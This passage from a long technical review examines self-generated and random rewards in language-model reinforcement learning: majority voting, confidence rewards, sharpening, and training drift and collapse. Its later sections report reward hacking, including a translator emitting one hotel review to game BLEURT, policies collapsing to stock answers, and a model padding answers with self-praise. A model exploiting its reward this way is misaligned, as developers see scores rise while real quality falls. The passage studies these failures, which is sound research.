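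Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got the opposite result. On the same model, scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because with random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero. Over hundreds of updates, a small push in a consistent direction can matter more than a large one that keeps changing direction.

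Their own explanation is that strong models lose less from random rewards. In a group of $G$ outputs with $n$ correct, a perfect reward gives the correct outputs a combined reward of $n(G-n)/G$ above the group mean. With 16 outputs, this is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Rewards assigned by coin toss give them zero on average, so the expected loss is smaller for the stronger model. This can explain why training disturbs strong models less, but an average of zero doesn't explain why their scores sometimes rise. Qwen isn't the only model that improves. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 updates, before training without clipping became unstable.

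The choice of algorithm may account for some of these differences. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left performance flat under simpler policy-gradient methods but could raise or lower it considerably under PPO and GRPO. GRPO also favored initially likely choices in a toy problem that involved no language.

Another possibility is that the models had seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found signs that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included popular benchmarks. Shown the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to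 retrieving stored answers. This would fit Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models they tested. The rewards not based on correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

But leaked answers can't explain the results in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). Mao, Yu and colleagues trained successive versions of OLMo-2, saved during its pretraining, on synthetic arithmetic problems. A version from the end of the main pretraining stage solved 2.5% of them. Correct rewards raised its score by 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added only 4.3. The next version had also trained on 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text and started at 13.5%. Random rewards raised its score by 26.8 points on average, because four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Even a model that can benefit from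 random rewards therefore doesn't do so reliably. Across the twelve versions from this later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than ten points.

Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Neither version of the training data contained a problem to solve, so the successful runs must have made better use of arithmetic the model already knew. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may just have learned to produce answers more reliably.

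Rewards can still matter, since the 2.5% model needed correct ones. But a gain from an intrinsic reward is hard to interpret without a random-reward control on the same model. In the RENT and coding studies described earlier, such controls reduced the apparent benefit of confidence rewards.

### What majority voting does to one problem

He and colleagues proved what happens when a program rewards agreement with the majority answer. Let $p$ be the policy's total probability of giving that answer. If training fully optimized the reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy, the new probability would be

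$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Real training makes one partial step in this direction and then votes again.

Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.40, the right answer 0.35, and other wrong answers 0.25 in total. With $\beta = 1$, each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e \approx 2.72$.

| Full steps | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
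|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The probability of the right answer shrinks in the same proportion as that of the other minority answers, because they all get the same reward. If the labels in the first two columns were swapped, the same steps would raise accuracy from 40% to 93%.

According to the theorem, the majority answer's probability approaches 1, and the remaining probability eventually shrinks by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ per full step. Solutions that lead to this answer keep their original relative probabilities. He et al. assume that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that every update increases its probability.

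The first assumption holds only if each vote uses enough samples. With eight samples and the starting probabilities above, the right answer gets more votes than the wrong favorite about 36% of the time. An early run of such votes could put the right answer ahead, and sharpening would then reinforce it, so the outcome with small groups depends partly on luck.

The KL penalty in the theorem is also relative to the latest policy, so its reference point moves with every step, whereas an ordinary penalty is relative to the starting model. With the same weight of 1 and an unchanged majority, the best policy under an ordinary penalty would stay at 0.64, the value in the table after one step. The theorem is more relevant to the many experiments that use a much smaller weight or no penalty.

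The proof's largest omission is that learning from one problem can affect the answers to others. It treats each problem's answer probabilities separately, but one set of weights produces them all. If training only moved the model's answer to each problem towards the starting model's majority answer, the trained model could never be more accurate than that initial vote. TTRL produced a model that was more accurate, so some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right.

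### Tests on single problems

He and colleagues tested both sharpening and this kind of transfer, using a confidence reward instead of voting. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, for 100 rounds of eight samples. The model's greedy answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more confident without changing whether its answer was correct.

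In a second test, they trained the model on six problems for which the output with the highest reward was mostly wrong. They trained on one problem at a time and then checked the model on two problems it had not trained on. Its answers to both went from wrong to right. Training that reinforced errors on one problem could therefore correct answers to another.

The two test problems were the ones that went from wrong to right in the first experiment. On both, the model's most confident output was already usually right, even though its greedy answer was wrong. Training on an unrelated problem probably made the model favor its confident outputs more in general, which helps wherever those outputs tend to be right. Two problems chosen this way don't show how often the training helps, or whether as many other problems got worse.

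### What sharpening is good for

Sharpening can be worth paying for even if it adds no knowledge. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, point out that self-training can't create information that the model lacks, but can make existing information easier to use. Their main example is finding the output with the highest probability under the starting model $\pi_0$:

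$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

A program can easily compute the probability of any given output, but finding the most likely output is computationally intractable in the worst case. Greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely token at each step, doesn't always find it. Suppose a model starts with "so" 60% of the time and follows it with one of three equally likely endings. Otherwise it starts with "thus" and always continues the same way. The greedy output starts with "so" and has a probability of 0.2, while the "thus" output has a probability of 0.4.

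Huang and colleagues call a model $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if it gives the most likely output a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. Once that probability exceeds one half, greedy generation is guaranteed to find it. One way to get there is to draw $N$ outputs per question, keep the one with the highest probability and fine-tune the model on the results. The number of samples required depends on the coverage coefficient

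$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the most likely output has a probability of 0.01 on every question, $C$ is 100, and the program needs roughly 100 samples per question to have a good chance of finding it. Huang and colleagues prove that no method that only samples from the starting model and reads off probabilities can avoid this dependence on $C$ in general. A method that explores with the policy being trained can sometimes avoid it.

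In the experiments, choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy generation, and fine-tuning the model on outputs selected this way gave it much of the same benefit. The extra sampling then happens during training, after which one sample can replace many. A service that answers the same kind of question millions of times could save a lot of computation.

This assumes that the most probable output is a good one. But a model may give its highest probability to one wording of a wrong answer while spreading a larger total probability over many correct solutions. A confidence reward would then strengthen the wrong answer, while a majority-vote reward would strengthen the right one.

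### Accuracy over many samples

Researchers often measure whether at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, a score called pass@$k$. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected score on a test of $M$ problems is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

The chance of getting at least one correct answer in several attempts can fall while single-attempt accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 10% of the time, and sharpening changes these rates to 95% and 1%. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 35% to 48%. With 50 attempts per problem, the average chance of at least one correct answer falls from almost 100% to about 70%, because the sharpened model rarely solves the second problem. In the earlier voting example, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts falls from 97% to 28% after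 three steps.

This measurement is still mostly missing for intrinsic rewards used on their own. Mao and colleagues, writing in September 2026, left measuring it for random rewards to future work. Kashirskiy and Makarov found a larger gain with five attempts than with one, but they combined a task reward with a novelty bonus, which works against sharpening. Five attempts are also too few to show whether a model can solve problems it could not solve before.

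Correct rewards may not pass this test either. Shao and colleagues see their results as support for the hypothesis that reinforcement learning with checkable answers, at the scale of open research projects, mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. If so, an intrinsic reward that only sharpens the model would differ from a task reward mainly in how often it sharpens towards the right answer.

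### An experiment to separate learning from sharpening

A decisive experiment would use several model families, each with the best prompt available, and problems written after the models' training data ended. One version of each model would train on the intrinsic reward, a second on the same rewards shuffled among the outputs in each group, and a third on correct answers. Shuffling keeps the rewards' size and spread but removes their connection to any particular output. Every version would need the same number of updates and at least eight runs, because Mao and colleagues' random-reward runs varied widely.

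The next step in the test would be to draw 1,024 outputs per problem from the starting model and each trained model, and to sort the problems by how often the starting model solved them. If training only sharpened the model, the gains should be large on the first attempt and shrink, or turn into losses, as the number of attempts grows. Accuracy should also fall on problems where the starting model usually gave the same wrong answer. If the model learned something new, it should stay ahead at 1,024 attempts and solve problems that the starting model never solved. It should also solve reworded versions of those problems, a check that Mao and colleagues suggest. If the shuffled rewards produce the same improvement, it can't be credited to the intrinsic reward.

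Even if the trained model clearly beat the base model at 1,024 attempts, that wouldn't prove the ability is entirely new. If the base model had a one in 100,000 chance of producing a solution on each attempt, the solution would appear in only about 1% of sets of 1,024 attempts, so training that raised the chance to one in ten would look like it had created the ability. For a user, though, that increase is much the same as the model acquiring the ability.

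Short numerical answers would also spoil the comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Lucky successes would be much rarer on problems that require a proof in Lean or a program that passes thorough tests.

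## How self-generated rewards drift from the objective, and what slows the drift

Many early experiments with confidence rewards were short. Intuitor, for example, used a single pass through the MATH problems. *PRISM* (Ghimire, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept the same settings but trained Qwen2.5-3B for about six passes with three confidence rewards. With all three, accuracy rose quickly in the first pass and later fell, although the model's self-certainty stayed high. This is drift, a growing gap between what the reward measures and what its designers want. It can end in collapse, when the reward is high but the outputs are repetitive, empty or wrong.

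He et al. concluded that drift is a basic limit of rewards computed from the model's own state, and that better engineering can only postpone collapse. Other teams attribute the drift to particular designs and have built versions that last longer before collapsing.

### Why a good proxy stops working

An intrinsic reward is a proxy, chosen because better outputs tend to score higher. Designers can check this only on outputs they already have, which mostly come from the starting model. Training then selects for high scores, and the highest-scoring outputs may be unlike almost all the outputs designers checked.

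Suppose 60% of a model's answers are good, with a reward of 0.7, and almost 40% are bad, with a reward of 0.5. One answer in 10,000 is nonsense that happens to get a reward of 1. Reward and quality then have a correlation of 0.999, and a sample of 1,000 answers would probably contain no nonsense. The table applies the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with smaller and smaller penalty weights $\beta$.

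| KL weight | Average reward | Good answers | Bad answers | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.62 | 60% | 40% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 91% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.04 | 0.77 | 77% | 0.3% | 23% |
| 0.03 | 0.94 | 21% | 0.02% | 79% |

The reward rises with each row, while the share of good answers rises and then falls. Training for longer with a weak penalty has a similar effect to moving down the table. The developer sees only the reward unless someone checks the answers.

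Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, published a reward in November 2026 whose loophole is easy to find. For an answer with $n$ words, of which $|V|$ are different, it is

$$r = \min\left(\frac{n}{50},\,1\right) + \frac{|V|}{n} + 0.3\,\mathbb{1}[\text{has a full stop, ! or ?}] - 0.3\,\mathbb{1}[n < 5]$$

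with a minimum of 0.01. A list of fifty different words and a full stop scores 1 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.3, the highest possible reward. (The paper gives a maximum of about 1.3.) A sensible 60-word explanation that uses 42 different words scores 2.0. Even the one-word answer "Rest." scores 1.02, because its only word counts as perfectly varied.

Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on this reward for about 170 updates. Its average answer grew from 34 tokens to 63 and from 2.1 sentences to 4.6. The answers did not turn into word lists, partly because of the strong KL penalty, which had an initial weight of 0.5. At that weight, the best policy would less than double the probability of a word list relative to that of the 60-word explanation, and such lists are extremely rare to begin with. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not measure medical correctness. They noticed no loss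 of accuracy but compared answers to only five questions.

Rewards that use outside information can fail in the same way. BLEURT is a network trained to score a translation against a human reference, so it is a learned task metric, not an intrinsic reward. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), Yan, Wang and colleagues trained an English-to-German system to raise its BLEURT score. The score went up by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The system often produced a German hotel review praising the location and the helpful staff, regardless of the English input. Two nearly identical versions of this review accounted for 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT scores the review 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

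Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation training data, which would have made such a sentence easy for the system to produce. They got a similar result in the other direction with another learned metric, BARTScore, where the favored output was "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. Two other metrics, COMET and UniTE, were much more robust. Training on them lowered BLEU by 15% to 39%, but the two metrics mostly continued to agree with each other. The same kind of reward can therefore be fragile or fairly robust, depending on how its developers built it.

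Reward models trained on human preferences also drift. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose continuously, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined. In their method, Dynalize, a language model periodically reads recent outputs and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every output. This automates what the Summary Loop's developers did by hand when they added a rule against each new trick. Training with Dynalize lasted longer and gave better results, but the language model still has to recognize a bad habit before it can write a penalty, and it may miss habits it shares.

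Ghimire and colleagues rewarded a policy only with scores from a model that grades each step of a solution. Accuracy rose and then fell suddenly while the grader's scores kept rising. Accuracy fell partly because the policy stopped putting its final answer in the box where the checking program looked for it. Adding self-certainty as a second reward encouraged the policy to follow instructions and made training stable.

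### How agreement and confidence collapse

Self-generated rewards can also reinforce answers that are consistent but wrong. An agreement reward gives the maximum score both to a policy that answers every question correctly and to one that answers "1" to every question, because their answers are perfectly consistent. On hard problems, the second policy is much easier to learn.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 competition problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote. On three separate competition sets, accuracy at first rose about as fast as in training with labels and roughly doubled. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. At the same moment, the agreement reward jumped and the policy moved sharply away from the starting model. Its outputs had become almost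 random tokens followed by a boxed final answer that was nearly the same for every problem.

Training included a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.001. Suppose the starting model would give the stock answer to a problem once in a billion attempts. Switching to that answer then adds a penalty of $0.001 \times \log(10^9) \approx 0.02$, while raising agreement from 60% to 100% adds 0.4 to the reward. A weight of 0.02 would be just enough for the penalty to exceed the gain in this example.

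He et al. tuned the penalty, sampling temperature, batch settings and number of samples for five different rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Nearly every setting eventually failed. They then combined the choices that had made training most stable, but the model still collapsed after around 1,000 updates, or about four passes through the data. A heavy enough penalty must prevent collapse, because it keeps the model close to where it started, but it also prevents most of the improvement.

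How training failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the raw probability of the whole output made answers very short. Rewards based on token entropy or average log-probability led the model to pad its answers with repeated text. If a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.40, adding 300 tokens of predictable repetition at −0.02 raises the average to about −0.12. Performance declined more slowly with self-certainty and majority voting, and didn't collapse during the first pass through the data.

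This ranking depends on the model and the questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared voting and self-certainty in long runs. Voting stayed stable on MATH for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialized in mathematics, while self-certainty collapsed after about 200 updates. Both rewards failed for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B on science questions and for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH.

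Collapse also damages some models more than others. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on code and general knowledge before and after they collapsed on mathematics. Models trained on self-certainty or entropy got worse at everything. The model trained by voting did about as well as before on code and general knowledge, and most of its reasoning remained orderly. Shafayat and colleagues saw random tokens instead, so training by voting can apparently ruin either the final answer alone or the whole text.

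*No Free Lunch* (2025) proposes one explanation for why performance rises and then falls. According to He and colleagues, the paper attributes the early gains to learning the right output format, and the later losses to the disappearance of transitional words, which the model is typically unsure about but which help it reason. He and colleagues object that base models collapse sooner than their fine-tuned versions, even though their outputs are more varied at the start. This objection doesn't refute the explanation, because it compares different models, while the explanation concerns what one model loses as its outputs become more predictable.

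### Sixty runs with no criteria

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026) describes an experiment in which the reward had no stated objective. Qwen3.5-2B answered 2,400 questions, mostly about itself, its possible feelings, and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the program asked the model what reward from 0 to 9 it wanted, without giving criteria, and used that number in GRPO. In half of the 60 runs, the program told the model that it was in training and could use the reward to shape itself. In the other half, it only asked for a grade.

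All the runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but after 600 updates the resulting models wrote very differently. Some wrote about bliss or love for the universe. One wrote like a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. One filled its answers with praise for their own quality, including a claim to deserve "a full Band 10/10". The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, while trained versions gave names including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

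The untrained model always denied having feelings or being conscious, but many of the trained ones claimed one or the other. Many also answered "Yes" to any question, so these claims are weak evidence about the models' internal states. Zhong calls the work "mostly a toy project" and did not test most of the design choices separately.

The experiment still shows how much chance can matter, because the 30 runs that used the same request for a reward differed only in their random sampling. A high grade for one unusual answer made similar answers more common, and since the same weights produced the grades, later grades could change too. The reward had no task to drift away from, so the result doesn't show that a self-grade with clear criteria would drift as far.

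### When errors cancel

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the pessimistic view. It analyzes the combined update from a whole batch of problems, which the sharpening theorem leaves out. Wilson and colleagues found that, at practical batch sizes, a problem's own samples account for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update based on votes was still expected to make correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

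What matters, on this account, is whether the wrong votes push the model in a common direction. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of wrong votes in a batch of $B$ problems. The size of the error that pushes the update sideways, relative to the size of the correct update, is $R$, where

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the sideways error and the correct signal for one problem. The alignment $\rho_e$ measures how far the errors on different problems point the same way, and $\rho_g$ does the same for the correct signals. Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong, errors and correct signals are equally large, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors have no common direction, $R$ is 0.22 with a batch of 256 problems and 0.08 with 2,560. If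 the errors are as aligned as the correct signals, $R$ is 0.35 with 256 problems and 0.31 with 2,560, and it stays above 0.30 at any batch size.

On five models, the errors from voting had hardly any common direction. Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between updates from separate halves of the same batch on Qwen3-4B-Base. It was 0.606 between two updates based on correct labels and 0.600 between one based on votes and one based on correct labels. Reversing 30% of the correct labels at random left the update's direction unchanged, but reversing the same share by a fixed rule, which targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, ruined it.

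This explains why voting can work so well at first, but it doesn't imply that voting will keep working. Training with labels still ended ahead in Wilson and colleagues' runs. They expect voting to fail on widespread misconceptions, and on problems the model sees so often that the errors add up. Once the model starts giving every problem the same answer, those errors also push training in a common direction, so larger batches wouldn't remove them.

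Repeated problems can't be the only cause of collapse, because accuracy on DAPO peaked around halfway through the first pass in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments. They used 16 problems per update, so the peak came after about 6,400 to 9,600 problems. These small batches may have contributed to the collapse. Wilson and colleagues found that the common direction of the correct signals dominates only in batches of more than about 40 to 50 problems. With 16 problems and the other assumptions of the example above, $R$ is 0.48 even when the errors are unrelated, although some of that error should average out over successive updates.

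If shared errors cause the drift, rewards from different models should help. *Co-RL* (Li, 2026) simultaneously trains several models that share no weights, using rewards derived from one another. Using models of different families and sizes, and rewording the questions, reduced their shared errors and made collapse less of a problem. Average gains on seven text benchmarks ranged from 3.0% to 8.6%, and the method sometimes beat training with labels. The models can still share misconceptions because developers train most of them on much the same web text.

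*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* likewise warns about tying rewards too closely to a model's own predictions. It adds that rewarding wrong answers too much and correct ones too little can create an imbalance. Random mistakes would not always cancel under such a reward, because they would all favor confident errors.

### Training that runs out of disagreement

A simple way to avoid collapse is to train on very few problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by voting on problem sets of different sizes, with 600 updates of 32 problems each in every run. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They repeated the three smaller sizes with three random seeds, and training collapsed in every run with 512 problems and in none with 32.

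The result is surprising at first, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest. He et al. think a small set changes the model's behavior only locally. After 600 updates, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and twice that with 512. Shafayat et al. also offer a compatible explanation, that a problem stops changing the model once all its samples give the same answer. A small set soon reaches that point, while a large one keeps supplying problems on which the samples disagree.

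Training can remain stable even when the votes are wrong. He et al. also trained on 32 problems chosen because the most common answer to each was wrong. After 100 updates, all the votes were wrong, yet scores on two separate competition sets had improved. This matches the single-problem tests, in which training that reinforced wrong answers also corrected answers to other problems. Training on a small set is therefore a safe way to get a limited gain, but it gives up the main attraction of training without labels, the enormous supply of questions.

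Shafayat and colleagues tested two methods that keep a larger set of problems. In one, they stored the starting model's majority votes and used them as labels throughout. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with continually recomputed votes. A stored vote may be wrong, but the policy can't change it, and giving the same answer to every problem is rewarded only on the few where that answer is stored. Storing votes is safer than using a frozen model to score confidence, which the policy could exploit in the Intuitor experiments by appending an easy, already solved problem.

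The other method was training only on the easiest third of DAPO. This prevented collapse over three passes and brought accuracy close to that of labelled training on the full set. The researchers chose the easy problems either by how often the starting model solved them, which needs labels, or by how many samples agreed with the majority, which doesn't. Both ways of choosing worked. But if only easy problems prevent collapse, the approach will be least useful on questions people can't answer themselves.

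### Selective use of confidence

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem with self-certainty is that it is averaged over the whole answer, so very high certainty on some tokens can hide doubt on others. In their runs with Intuitor's reward, average certainty rose while accuracy on MATH fell to zero for two of the models. When they rewarded only the most certain tenth of the tokens, accuracy rose quickly but later fell a long way. Rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain.

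The SIF method sorts the tokens of each answer from most to least certain and averages the certainty within several windows along this ranking. One answer beats another if it is more certain in enough of the windows. An answer that beats at least three quarters of the other answers to the same question gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. SIF excludes answers that are too short to compare and skips questions on which all the rewards are equal. A burst of certainty in one part of an answer is therefore no longer enough to earn a reward, but an answer that is confidently wrong throughout can still earn one.

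The table shows average accuracy on twelve mathematics and science tests after training on MATH. For Intuitor, voting and labelled training, Lu and colleagues used the checkpoint with the best validation score.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Intuitor | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
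| SIF, final checkpoint | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| SIF, best checkpoint | 26.9 | 39.1 | 46.6 |
| GRPO with labels | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

SIF lost at most 1.3 points between its best and last checkpoints, which is good evidence that it slows drift. It also beat labelled training on both Qwen models. Better information about which answers are right is unlikely to explain that result, since the labels are always correct and SIF's reward doesn't depend on checking answers.

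The labelled runs may have had less training signal. When a model already solves a problem 95% of the time, all eight samples in a group are correct in about two thirds of cases, and correct labels then produce no update. Some answers are still more certain than others, so SIF keeps training the model. This can help if the model has habits left to improve. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B initially solved 50.0% of MATH500 but only 33.0% of the much easier GSM8K, which is another sign that mathematics was not its main difficulty. After SIF, it solved 79.6% of GSM8K.

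On Qwen3-1.7B, part of SIF's lead seems to come from self-certainty rather than from the selection. SIF's final checkpoint raised accuracy on AIME from 10.0% to 17.3% but lowered it on GSM8K from 88.1% to 83.6%. Intuitor did nearly the same, with 15.2% and 82.9%, while labelled training reached 14.6% on AIME and stayed at 88.2% on GSM8K. Training on certainty apparently changed how this model answers, which helped on hard problems and hurt on easy ones. Labelled training did best on Llama, which has also gained less than Qwen from label-free rewards in other studies. Giving the reward of 1 to random answers while keeping SIF's filtering would show how much of the advantage depends on certainty.

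### Knowing when to stop

The most reliable remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls, but finding that point requires some labelled problems. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same update, so this small set was enough to choose the stopping point. Choosing the weight of a KL penalty also requires labels. In the example with the nonsense answers, a weight of 0.05 is better than both 0.1 and 0.04, but a developer can't tell this from the average reward, which keeps rising as the weight falls.

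Small question sets, stored votes, easy problems chosen by agreement, and SIF's final checkpoint can all be used without labels during training, but researchers used labels to find out that they work. He and colleagues' limit of 128 problems comes from one model trained for 600 updates, so a developer with another model would have to trust that the limit carries over or check it with labels.

Some warning signs can be measured without labels. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, the agreement reward and the KL divergence jumped suddenly at the time of the collapse. Ghimire and colleagues found that the three confidence rewards barely correlated with accuracy over the course of training, so those rewards were useless as a warning, but answers began to grow longer when accuracy began to fall. With the step-by-step grader, however, length stayed steady while accuracy dropped. A developer therefore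 has to know how a particular reward fails before choosing what to watch.

He et al. used the timing of collapse to test starting models. They trained each model on rewards from majority vote and recorded the collapse step, the update at which the reward's accuracy fell below 1%. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with labels. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 updates. Testing all seven used about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training them with labels.

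The paper says that this diagnostic needs no labels, but it defines the reward's accuracy by comparison with the correct answers. A jump in agreement might serve as a label-free substitute, though He and colleagues didn't test that. The need for labels matters mainly to developers who have only questions, since anyone choosing a model for labelled training already has labels. The correlation is also based on only seven models. Three collapsed within 22 updates and the other four lasted past 110, so the correlation partly reflects a difference between two groups.

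### What would settle the dispute

A reward based only on agreement or confidence scores some wrong policies as highly as the right one, no matter how the formula is refined. A correct outside check avoids this flaw, but imperfect checks such as BLEURT and the preference models share it. It is still unclear whether training must eventually reach those wrong policies or can keep improving for as long as anyone would want to run it.

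Answering this question would take a much longer run than any of these. A team could train several model families for perhaps 5,000 updates on tens of thousands of hard questions, using large batches, fixing all settings in advance and choosing no checkpoints with labels. It would compare SIF, stored votes and groups of different models with labelled training, and would check accuracy only afterwards. If one of the label-free methods kept up with labelled training on every model, drift would be a fault of the earlier designs. If accuracy rose and then fell under all of them, even at different times, He and colleagues' view would be much harder to reject.

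Such a run should also record how closely the errors on different problems align. If that alignment always grew before accuracy fell, developers would know what to prevent. They could test the idea by adding questions with popular wrong answers and checking whether collapse came sooner. The same experiment would be far more expensive for stories and essays, because developers would have to pay people to read outputs from every stage of training to check accuracy.
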